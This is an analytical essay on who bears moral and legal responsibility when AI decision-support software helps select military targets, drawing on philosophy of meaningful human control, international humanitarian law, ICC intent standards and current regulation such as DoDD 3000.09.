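Simpson's argument works less well for a particular strike. His main case is a commander whose software recommends a surprising plan of battle. He models it on the 2016 Go match in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that expert commentators found unthinkable. A commander cannot judge such a plan on its merits, only by the system's general reliability. Simpson therefore absolves her of blame if she uses the system as directed, even when the plan looks ordinary. That goes too far for targets. Although nobody may be able to tell in advance whether an odd plan is brilliant, somebody can usually find out whether a building is a school. The officials who authorised the software months earlier could not have checked that building, and it would be strange if their approval excused everyone who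 could.

Simpson also separates being responsible from being blameworthy. On his account, some person or institution is always responsible for a mistaken killing, but possibly no one deserves blame. Everyone can be free of blame only if the expected harm is proportionate to the good, and the risk to non-combatants is lower than without the system and as low as technology allows. Whether this answers Sparrow depends on whether the relatives are owed someone to blame or only someone who is responsible.

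Another reply is that responsibility can be shared. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command solves the problem. This reply fits advisory systems, because many people contribute to each strike, and each can be responsible for a different failure. An analyst may be responsible for an outdated file and a commander for a quota that left no time to update it, and the fault of one does not reduce the blame of the other.

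Sharing responsibility fails when everyone has a good reason to rely on someone else. Engineers may count on operators to catch errors, operators on the engineers' tests, and the commander on both, so nobody looks at the evidence about the person on the list. The chain of command helps only if people pass on what they know along with the decision, and the *Post* reports that in Gaza they often did not.

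Some philosophers suggest that a person of high enough standing could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, even without any other causal link to it. Navies have long held captains answerable for their ships in a similar way, whoever was steering. Such an agreement would give victims' relatives someone to turn to and give the officer a strong reason to test the system first. But agreeing to answer for something does not make a person guilty of it, any more than guaranteeing a friend's loan makes someone the borrower. It might be fair to make the officer pay compensation or resign on that basis, but it would not be fair to punish them as a wrongdoer.

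The agreement to accept responsibility must also be free and informed. A general can study a system and decline to use it, but a reviewer whose superior assigns him to the job has hardly accepted anything. In Matthias's account, even the ordinary operator accepts responsibility only because the manual describes what the machine will do. A reviewer who signs off without some equivalent, such as an honest description of when the software fails, accepts a risk of unknown size.

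### Tracking and tracing

These replies identify people who can answer for using the system, but they do not ensure that anyone examines each person it proposes as a target. Meaningful human control is supposed to provide both the answerable people and the examination. According to Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, the British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Many states liked it, partly because it allowed some autonomy in weapons, but governments and engineers still had no detailed account of what it required.

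Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being in the loop is not enough, partly because a person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. To say what is missing, they draw on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions for a technical system.

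The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Kozlovski quotes a later formulation that requires this person to be able to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

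Followers of this approach count people and procedures as part of the system. A targeting program that scores people by their phones and contacts does not respond to the fact that someone is a rescue worker. The program and a human reviewer together satisfy tracking if the reviewer looks for such facts and removes the rescue worker from the list, but not if the reviewer confirms only that the target is male, no matter how many people sign off.

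Tracing is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. One officer who understands the software and accepts responsibility for using it might be enough, even if that officer never sees a target's name. The officer could then answer for the decision to use the software even though nobody could explain why it selected a particular person. For advisory systems, tracing therefore requires someone who answers for the particular attack as well as someone who answers for using the software.

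Kozlovski objects that the framework assumes weighing reasons leads to one answer, when often it does not. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they are not exactly equal either, and there is no common unit for measuring them. Kozlovski's military example is an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Negotiation and punishment may both be defensible. A program could give every consideration a weight and calculate the best response, but the weights would be made up.

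Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking do not solve this problem. One of them ranks reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. Under it, a self-driving car would let its passenger drive until she failed to brake for an obstacle. But ranking reasons this way requires a common measure, which may not exist. Tracing is also harder when software recommends one of two defensible options, because the person who follows the recommendation can list the reasons for that option but cannot explain why it was chosen over the other.

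In targeting, the objection applies most clearly to judgements of proportionality. Software that ranks strikes by a single score has a judgement built into it about how many deaths a military advantage is worth, and the commander may not notice. The objection has less force when the software is identifying people or objects. Whether a building is a school, for example, has a right answer even if the evidence is poor. Kozlovski also allows that a rough explanation may be enough for assigning blame, if it shows that the decision was not based on clearly bad reasons.

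### The human as safeguard and as scapegoat

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini have argued that weapon systems need a human for three purposes, and Amoroso and colleagues apply the idea to decision support. As a "fail-safe actor", the person catches failures that the system cannot correct itself. As an "accountability attractor", the person can be held to account. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, decides whether to use force.

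The last of these roles is easier to understand in cases where the reasons support more than one defensible answer. Kozlovski describes Ruth Chang's view that people in such cases can commit themselves to one option and so make the choice their own. A commander does this when deciding that a military advantage is not worth the likely deaths, but an officer who adopts a ranking without noticing that it contains such a choice has not made that commitment.

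A reviewer who rubber-stamps strikes can fill the accountability role without serving as a fail-safe. Investigators know whom to call because the reviewer's name is on the approval, but the reviewer never had a chance of spotting the mistake. Amoroso and colleagues call this a "procedural façade of control". It may be worse than having no reviewer, because the designers, the commander and the public may be less vigilant if they believe someone is checking.

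In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator may then take the blame. Elish studied several high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems, and the press coverage of them. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, and this protects the technological system. This can happen without anyone intending it. The operator was there, pressed the button and is easy to identify, whereas a bad design or an impossible workload results from many people's choices.

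Amoroso and colleagues describe incentives that seem to point the other way. An operator who overrides the software takes the blame personally if the override goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the software. Both accounts can be true at different times. A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble in their career approves the software's recommendation before anything has gone wrong, but after a scandal that approval makes them the obvious person to blame.

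The known military cases only partly support Elish's idea of the crumple zone. No public account shows a low-ranking reviewer taking the blame for a strike in Gaza or at Minab, and so far hardly anyone of any rank has taken it. The idea is therefore more of a warning that a trial or inquiry might blame such a reviewer if it looked only for the last person who approved the strike.

### Does speed wear down moral judgement?

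The conditions so far concern a person at the moment of decision. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* focuses more on what years of working with fast systems do to people. She sees three obstacles to moral judgement. The first is psychological. People under pressure fall back on quick, automatic reasoning and tend to trust the computer.

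Another obstacle is that operators do not classify things the way the machine does. Schwarz describes a neural network trained to tell wolves from dogs that had learned to use the backgrounds of the photographs, since wolves tended to appear on snow and dogs on grass. A soldier who has served under a commander for some time may know that commander's prejudices and when to question an order, but a soldier reading a score has no such knowledge of what produced it.

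The remaining obstacle is time pressure. Schwarz argues that systems designed to predict and recommend create a sense of urgency, so people act when they should deliberate. Over time, this may cause a "de-skilling of moral faculties", in which people who no longer make hard decisions lose the ability to make them, or even to feel that they are hard.

Schwarz makes a plausible case but does not measure any loss of judgement. She cites a 2017 thesis by Ilse Verdiesen, who found that military personnel in particular tended to see autonomous weapons as having a mind of their own. That may show confusion about who is deciding, but not that anyone's judgement declined. To show a decline, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or compare similar units that worked at the same pace with and without the software.

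One could also reply that targeting was routine long before AI. Military staff worked through lists, forms and casualty limits, and a limit of five civilian deaths per strike can dull the conscience whether or not software proposed the target. Human judgement was no guarantee against mistakes either. The strike at El Burr in Somalia was a mistake, and no account of it mentions AI.

The reply shows that software did not create the problem, though it may make it worse. Staff who must find their own targets have to look at some evidence about each one, if only to write the file. When software supplies the finished proposal, they can avoid looking at any. Routine is not always harmful, however, since the two-source rule that Israeli analysts reportedly followed before the war was a routine that made people look at evidence.

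### Records and answers

Armies could try to secure accountability by recording the data the software used, the score it gave, what appeared on the screen, who approved the strike and how long they took. A record showing that a reviewer had 20 seconds and no access to the file could protect that reviewer from becoming a scapegoat. It could also show that someone received a warning and ignored it.

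Kozlovski calls a person *answerable* for a decision if they can explain or justify it. An inquiry can learn from a log that an officer approved a strike at 2.14 in the morning, but only a person can tell it why the strike seemed right, accept that it was wrong and promise to change how the unit works. If the officer's whole explanation is that the score was high, the relatives still do not know why the man died, even though the record is complete.

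Better explanations from the software would help only partly. Kozlovski warns that some explanation methods produce a plausible story about an output instead of a true account of how the system reached it. He also quotes Santoni de Sio's view that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. An explanation is useful if it reaches someone with the standing and enough time to reject the software's proposal.

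### Four tests for a decision point

These conditions suggest four tests for any moment when a person might change who or what will be attacked.

- *Authority*: do the rules give this person the power to stop or change the attack, or to set the terms on which others approve it?
- *Relevant knowledge*: does the person know the facts that bear on the decision, or could they reasonably find them out?
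- *Enough time*: can they examine those facts and think about them before they must decide?
- *Real ability to change the outcome without penalty*: if they say no, does the attack stop or change, and can they say no without suffering for it?

A person who passes all four tests can fairly be held responsible for the decision. Failing one usually, but not always, weakens the case for blame. Ignorance does not excuse people who chose not to find out, and those who know that a target is a clinic must refuse even if it requires some personal sacrifice. The tests concern moral responsibility; criminal law may require more, such as intent.

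Imagine a lieutenant called Hale who reviews proposals from software that ranks suspected fighters. She has 120 proposals to clear in a ten-hour shift, which gives her five minutes for each. Her screen shows a name, an age, a score, an address and a note that the target's phone is at home. She can ask for the intelligence behind a score, but getting and reading a file takes 40 minutes. Each morning her major puts up a list of how many targets each reviewer has approved, and last month the reviewer with the fewest approvals lost his post.

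One night Hale approved a strike on a man who turned out to be a rescue worker. His score was high because he often changed phones and visited the homes of wounded fighters. The rules forbid any attack without a reviewer's approval, so Hale had the authority to stop the strike by rejecting him, though doing so would have put her job at some risk. She did not know what had raised his score. She could have opened his file, but nothing distinguished him from the other 119 people, and opening every file would have taken 80 hours. She helped to cause his death and owes an honest account of what she saw and did, but it would be unfair to blame her for failing to discover who he was.

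Small changes to the story would alter that judgement. If the address on her screen had been a clinic's, five minutes would have been enough time, and fear of losing her post would have been a poor excuse. If she had already learned that several of the people she had approved were rescue workers, she would have had good reason to open files like this one and to tell the major what was happening.

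The major never saw the man's name, but he set the quota, knew how long a file took to read, and had weeks to reconsider. If he was free to change the quota, he passes all four tests for the decision to run the reviews this way. Suppose he now cuts the load to 12 proposals a shift and stops posting the list. Hale would then have 50 minutes for each person, enough to read every file. If she approved another rescue worker without opening his file, that strike would be hers to answer for.

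## Who answers in law, and for what?

The major who set Hale's quota may be to blame for the rescue worker's death without having committed a crime. The law of war gives duties to the people who plan attacks, but a breach is a war crime only if it is serious and, usually, committed with intent. A state can owe compensation for a strike even if nobody in its army is guilty of a crime.

### Those who plan or decide

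The duty to take precautions comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article's main obligations, including verifying targets, fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but customary law, which binds all states, imposes largely the same duties.

A commander who approves a strike decides upon it, and so does an operator whose approval is enough to launch one. Staff who build the file and choose the weapon are planning it. When Switzerland joined the Protocol, it declared that these duties bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit. Under that declaration, a lieutenant approving names on a list would have had no duty under this rule to verify them. Switzerland withdrew the declaration in 2005.

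The rule's wording less clearly covers an officer who sets the threshold above which software proposes someone as a target. She has no particular attack in mind, but her choice helps determine whom the attacks will hit, and setting such criteria is an ordinary part of planning a campaign. If the rule did not cover her, an army could avoid the duty by making its decisions earlier. An engineer who trained the model years before, for any army that might buy it, is in a different position because he was not planning an attack.

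Two other duties in Article 57 also bind people who did not plan the attack. One requires forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which arguably covers work such as keeping the list of protected sites up to date. The other is to call off a mistaken attack, though the United Kingdom declared on ratifying the Protocol that this duty binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel the attack. A pilot who sees children in the yard of the target building must therefore break off if she can, even though others planned the strike.

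Dorsey and Bo warn that targeting software may constrain or even exclude human involvement in "legally significant decisions". Everyone bound by Article 57 would remain bound, because its duties fall on people, whatever tools they use. Staff who let software choose the targets have still planned the attacks, so the duties apply to them.

### What "feasible" demands

Many states consider both humanitarian and military factors when judging whether a precaution is feasible. A commander therefore has to weigh the civilian lives a precaution is likely to save against its military drawbacks, such as extra risk to soldiers or a target that gets away.

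Suppose a staff has a list of 100 houses and expects ten of them to belong to people who are not fighters. Watching every house by drone for two more hours would take 200 drone hours and expose eight of the ten mistakes. If drones are available and the occupants are unlikely to leave, the staff should watch the houses. If the only drones are protecting a convoy under fire, the commander can keep them there. But bombing the houses unwatched may still be unlawful, since she could wait or attack only the houses for which she already has good evidence. She would have a stronger case for bombing them if rocket crews inside were about to fire.

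In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and direct their forces to use the technical means available to identify them. Better software can therefore make the duty more demanding. A commander with a program that reliably recognises schools may have to use it, and an operator who can open the intelligence behind a score has one more feasible check to make.

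Courts judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done at the time, without hindsight. In 2003 the same tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. To judge excessive harm, it asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected it, making reasonable use of the information available. Under this test, an honest mistake is excusable, but failing to check available information is not. A file's contents count as available if an operator has the time and access to open it, even if he doesn't.

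A reasonable commander may rely on software whose workings she cannot understand, just as she relies on radar, if someone has tested it in similar conditions and told her how often it is wrong. Without those results, she has no good basis for trusting it. This standard could weaken if most commanders come to accept the software's scores without checking what they are based on, because experienced officers may then tell a court that doing so is reasonable.

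### Why a number cannot settle proportionality

Proportionality requires judgement. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that decision-support systems may reduce that judgement to a calculation. She sees them as the next step in a longer trend towards replacing legal and ethical judgement with numerical thresholds and statistical models.

One of her examples, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, predates AI. It is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The *New York Times* reported that July that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved them all. The cut-off determined who made the decision, but a strike above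 or below it could still be unlawful.

A cut-off limits expected civilian deaths without weighing them against the military advantage of the strike. Under a limit of five deaths, staff could approve a strike expected to kill four civilians in order to destroy an empty truck, even though that harm would be excessive. The same limit would hold up a strike expected to kill eight civilians that would stop a rocket attack on a city. If staff read the limit as permission, they may also stop looking for ways to reduce four expected deaths to one. The duty to take precautions requires them to look for such ways even when four deaths would not be excessive.

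A single number can also leave out uncertainty about the target. Suppose a file lists three expected bystander deaths for one fighter killed. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the man is a fighter and a 60 per cent chance that he is at home, the strike has only a 54 per cent chance of killing a fighter. The expected bystander deaths are the same whether or not he is home, and he may be a civilian too. Over many such strikes, about 5.7 civilians would die for each fighter killed, almost twice the ratio in the file.

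The value of a military advantage depends on the commander's plan and can change within hours, so even a perfect forecast of deaths would not determine it. A bridge matters much more while an enemy column is approaching it than after the column has crossed. Dorsey therefore stresses reasoning in language and in context, and warns of decisions that are "algorithmically justified" but break the law. A commander should be able to explain why striking a particular target on a particular day was worth the resulting deaths.

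There is a good case for using software to aid that judgement. Dorsey accepts that it can sometimes help protect civilians, and cites work by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski on using AI to reduce civilian harm. People often misjudge how many others are inside a building, particularly late in a shift. A program could compare past forecasts with the results of strikes, account for the hour and the building's layout, and alert staff when a bus approaches. If it predicted deaths better than people do, ignoring it could breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

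But the program would need reliable records of past harm. In Somalia, Airwars' lowest count of civilian deaths is about 18 times the number the US military has confirmed. A program that learned from the official figure might give commanders confidence in strikes that a cautious person would have questioned.

### What makes a strike a war crime

Breaking these rules does not automatically make someone a criminal. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A man who blows up an airliner to claim insurance on its cargo therefore intends the passengers' deaths, even though he would be just as happy if they survived.

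Two war crimes matter most for targeting. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The Protocol's proportionality rule contains neither "clearly" nor "overall", so a disproportionate strike can be unlawful without being this second crime. The Statute also applies the second crime only to international armed conflicts, not to civil wars.

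Delegating proportionality judgements to software might make this second crime harder to prove. A footnote to the court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges interpret the Statute, requires the perpetrator to have made the value judgement about excessive harm. A commander who let a software score decide whether the harm was excessive could argue that she never made that judgement. A court could answer that anyone who orders a strike knowing it will kill forty civilians and one minor fighter has made it, whatever the score. That answer is more persuasive for extreme cases than for ordinary strikes that fall within a numerical limit.

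An honest mistake can also defeat a charge. Article 32 excuses a person whose mistake of fact removes the intent or knowledge needed for the crime, and the Statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable. If an officer approved the Minab strike believing that the school was a naval building, he did not intend to attack a school, even if he was careless about the date of his images. He may still be morally to blame for his ignorance. He may also have breached the duty to verify the target, and his own army could punish him for neglecting his duties.

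Under Article 28, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew, or should have known, that the crimes were happening or about to happen, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30 sets, so Article 28 seems to fit a commander who never asked how her staff were using a system. But it generally requires someone else to have committed a crime.

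The court's reach is also limited, mainly to crimes committed on the territory of its members or by their nationals. Palestine joined in 2015, and the judges have treated Gaza as within the court's jurisdiction, which Israel disputes. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court could not try anyone for the Minab strike unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. In November 2024 the judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister, partly for failing as civilian superiors to prevent or punish attacks on civilians. On that charge, the prosecutor's material allowed the judges to make findings on only two attacks. Their public summary does not mention AI.

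### An operator, a commander and a developer

In a hypothetical war between two members of the court, one side's software lists an ambulance driver as a fighter because his phone is often near the phones of wounded fighters, and a strike kills him. Sergeant Orr, the operator, approved the strike, sincerely believing that the man was a fighter. Colonel Lund, Orr's commander, had read a test report showing that at least a dozen of the 200 people on the list were ambulance drivers, and had ordered her staff to work through the list anyway. Pell, who developed the software, had found the fault months earlier and left it out of the manual to protect a contract.

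Orr did not intend to attack a civilian, so he is not guilty of that war crime even if he was careless. The result would have been different if his screen had shown the man driving a marked ambulance every day for a week. He would then have known whom he was attacking, and an order from Lund would not have excused him.

Lund is the hardest of the three to judge. Article 28 cannot be used against her, because Orr committed no crime for her to prevent, and software cannot commit one. A prosecutor could instead use Article 25, under which a person can commit a crime "through another person" who is innocent. The prosecutor would have to show that Lund was virtually certain that civilians on the list would be attacked. That is a serious case, because she had the report and nobody was removing ambulance drivers from the list. Lund would reply that she wanted to kill fighters and could not tell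 which names were the drivers'. If the report had said only that the software "sometimes" confused drivers with fighters, the case at the ICC would probably fail.

Pell understood the fault best but is probably the least likely to be convicted of a war crime. Under the Statute, a person who assists a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and Pell wanted the contract, not the driver's death. The ICC can try only natural persons, so it cannot try the company. National courts might still convict Pell of fraud or order the company to pay damages.

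### Does accepting an error rate amount to intent?

Lund's position resembles the one that Amoroso and colleagues attribute to Israel. They argue that by using Lavender despite its reported error rate of about 10 per cent, Israel accepted "even the virtual certainty of engaging impermissible targets". In their view, this breaches the rules on distinction and proportionality. The individuals involved would be criminally responsible to the extent that it also meets the definitions of the crimes of attacking civilians or causing excessive harm.

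In 2014 the ICC's appeals judges adopted "virtual certainty" as the standard for interpreting Article 30 in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader convicted over his use of child soldiers. The chance of hitting at least one wrong target over many strikes seems to meet that standard. If each name has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance is 65 per cent for ten strikes and over 99.99 per cent for a hundred.

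But this certainty concerns the list as a whole, whereas a charge of attacking civilians concerns a particular attack and whom the attacker meant to hit. For each name, the officer can say that she thought the man was a fighter and that the odds were nine to one that she was right. She can hold each of these beliefs while knowing that some of them are false, just as a careful historian can stand by every sentence in her book while expecting it to contain errors.

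Defenders of such a system might compare it to ordinary bombing. An air force that drops a thousand bombs knows that some will miss and kill civilians, but that knowledge alone does not mean it intends to attack them. The comparison is imperfect because a wrongly listed man is killed by a bomb aimed at him, not by one that missed a lawful target. Still, the officer aimed at him because she believed he was a fighter, which is a mistake of fact.

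Her defence gets weaker as the share wrongly flagged rises. If nine names in ten were wrong, no officer could plausibly claim to have believed that each man was a fighter. The law sets no error rate at which such a belief stops being plausible. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify whether a one-in-ten chance that he is a civilian is enough doubt. An attack could breach that rule without being an intentional attack on a civilian.

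Whether the errors follow a pattern also matters. An officer who knows only that one name in ten is wrong cannot tell whom she is endangering. If she knows that the mistakes fall heavily on civil defence workers, has a list of those workers, and chooses not to check the names against it, it becomes harder to believe that she mistook them for fighters. Evidence of that kind would be more useful to a prosecutor than the overall error rate.

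The error rate is even weaker evidence of the crime of causing excessive harm. At 10 per cent, misidentification adds an average of 0.1 civilian deaths per strike on a single person. If commanders in Gaza accepted about 15 bystander deaths for a low-level militant, a court would need to look mainly at that limit, because a perfectly accurate target list would barely change the expected number of civilian deaths.

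Amoroso and colleagues also make their argument as a case about precautions, and it is most convincing in that form. An army that knows one name in ten is wrong, and has the staff and files to find many of the mistakes, must look for them if it feasibly can. Proving a breach of that duty does not require showing that anyone meant to kill a civilian, so it is not enough to prove a war crime.

### Where recklessness is enough

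A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Recklessness describes many of the worst possible uses of targeting software better than intent or carelessness does, but courts disagree about whether it is enough for a war crime.

In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. On that view, Lund would be at serious risk of conviction even if her report had described the ambulance problem only as a substantial risk. ICC judges have moved in the opposite direction. In 2007, at an early stage of the Lubanga case, they accepted that a person could intend a result by foreseeing it as a risk and reconciling himself to it. Judges rejected that view in another case in 2009, and again in the later Lubanga judgments.

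National courts do not have to follow the ICC's approach. German criminal law, for instance, generally treats a person as intending a result if he thought it possible and accepted it. The same commander could therefore face a stronger case in a national court than at the ICC.

A broad recklessness rule could deter lawful attacks, because every commander knows that some attacks will go wrong and may fear prosecution. But recklessness covers only unreasonable risks, so a commander who tested the software, set aside time for checks and stopped when errors appeared would have a good defence. One who cancelled the checks to keep up with the list would not, though under the ICC's rule that commander might also escape conviction.

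### When the state answers

A claim against a state avoids much of this difficulty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, including acts that break their orders. The claimant must show that the force broke a rule but need not identify which soldier was at fault. If an analyst relied on an old file, a commander left no time for checking and an engineer forgot to add a warning, each failing may be too small to prosecute, but together they may show that the force did not do everything feasible.

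The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how a state can pay when no individual stands trial. An American aircraft hit the building during NATO's campaign and killed three Chinese journalists. The planners meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency nearby, but an intelligence officer had got its location wrong, and the databases used to catch such errors did not show the embassy's current site. The committee that reviewed the campaign thought it wrong to hold the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the target. It also advised against charging senior leaders, because another agency had given them false information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

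The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, calling the payment voluntary and admitting no legal liability. It paid another $28 million for the damage to the embassy. That targeting process used no AI. If outdated intelligence did cause the strike at Minab, the two cases would be very similar, except that Iran has far less leverage over the United States than China had.

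A state is not liable for every mistake, however. If its forces took all feasible precautions and still hit the wrong building, they may have broken no rule. Claimants also need a court with jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced that it was ending the treaty Iran had used to sue it there. The United States could therefore owe Iran compensation for Minab without any court having the power to order payment.

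### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to examine any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it develops, buys or adopts, and to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Software that ranks people is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and it is debatable whether it is a means or method of warfare.

A narrow reading limits means of warfare to things that inflict or deliver harm, such as missiles and the aircraft that carry them. A broader definition might oblige lawyers to review every map and spreadsheet in a headquarters. On a wider reading, an army that starts choosing targets from a machine's list has changed its method of attack, which probably affects civilians more than a new fuse would. The wider reading makes more sense if it requires review only of software whose output helps determine whom or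 what forces attack, which would include Lavender but not a weather forecasting program.

Applying Article 36 would solve only part of the problem, because a review examines a system for its expected use and a unit may use it differently. If Lavender began as a database, as some analysts think, lawyers could have approved it without considering strikes based on its scores. A commander could also change who appears on the list by lowering the threshold or retraining the model after the review. A review would be of little use unless it specified the permitted uses and settings and lawyers repeated it after any major change.

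### The rules as they stand

Most recent rule-making concerns autonomous weapons, so much of it does not reach software that only advises.

| Rule or process | Legal force | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions in attack (Article 57 and customary law) | Binding | Yes, through the people who use it |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Binding on parties to the Protocol | Disputed |
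| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Defense Department | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Form of the future text undecided | Outside their subject |

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, semi-autonomous weapons can include those that identify, prioritise or point out targets while an operator selects among them. The same ranking software could therefore come under the directive inside a missile system but not on a separate planning screen. The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that officials can waive the required senior review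 "in cases of urgent military need".

People on both sides of the debate have misread the directive. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the department thought it banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

A new version of the directive may change its scope. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Software such as Maven could then fall within the directive. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the update was still pending in late July and favours more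 modest changes to the definitions.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, already applies to military AI in general. The more than fifty states that have endorsed it commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when there is good reason not to. These commitments fit decision support well, but the declaration is not legally binding and creates no body to check whether states keep them.

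Governments at the UN have negotiated over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. On 29 October 2026, in a General Assembly committee, 163 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, objections from a few of the convention's 128 parties blocked treaty talks in Geneva. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law governs the technology.

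A group of government experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument the parties settled for instead. The Swiss chair called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters, but Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one.

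Even a binding treaty from these talks might not cover Lavender and Maven, because the UN guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons in a way that excludes systems with an operator's approval, however brief. A separate General Assembly resolution from December 2024 covers military AI more broadly, but it asked for views and set no rules.

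## Who can take responsibility before the system is ever used?

Pell, the developer who left a known fault out of the manual, would probably escape conviction for the ambulance driver's death. Yet he understood the fault before anyone else and could have fixed it without the danger and time pressure of combat. Conn and Bode (2025) argue in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* that people in his position should answer for their choices, even if a strike comes years later.

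Conn and Bode would start by asking who permitted a military AI system's deployment, and who was answerable for each step of its development and testing. They object to the way debates about military AI usually begin, with someone supposing that a system has misidentified a civilian and then asking who is responsible. That framing treats the machine as having acted and considers people only afterwards.

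Conn and Bode's main reason is that people have more control over an AI system before it is used than during use. A commander can predict fairly well what a conventional weapon will do, so if it kills the wrong person, investigators can look for a mistake by the user, an earlier mistake in design or purchase, or physical damage to the weapon. An AI system is most independent when in use, and its users may be unable to predict what it will do. Before then, engineers choose its data, testers can hold it back and officials can decline to buy it. Conn and Bode conclude that decision-makers at any stage could, and possibly should, be accountable if their choices made the outcome worse. They accept that this may require new law.

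The argument fits autonomous weapons better than software that only advises. Sergeant Orr, who approved the strike on the driver, still had control at the moment of use because he could have rejected the name. But he did not know, as Pell did, that the software confused ambulance drivers with fighters. With advisory software, the case for looking at earlier stages depends less on who had control than on who had the knowledge the operator needed.

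Early control is also general. Someone who chooses training data can make mistakes about ambulance drivers rarer, but cannot decide whether a particular driver lives. That person can be responsible for the kinds of mistakes a system makes and how often it makes them. Whether anyone should have caught a particular mistake before a strike is a separate question.

### Nine stages and what each leaves behind

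To find the people concerned, Conn and Bode use a framework they helped write, IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024). IEEE SA is the standards body of an international association of engineers. The framework divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages, which can overlap, and adds five activities that continue throughout, such as assessing risk and handing on responsibility and knowledge. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which draws on 49 specialists from around the world, recommends practices for each stage. For software that proposes suspected fighters, the stages are roughly as follows.

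| Stage | Decision | Who makes it | What they can know then | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Whether to build it, for what use and within what limits | Political and military leaders | The need, the law and the likely kinds of mistake | Purpose, forbidden uses and the reasons for both |
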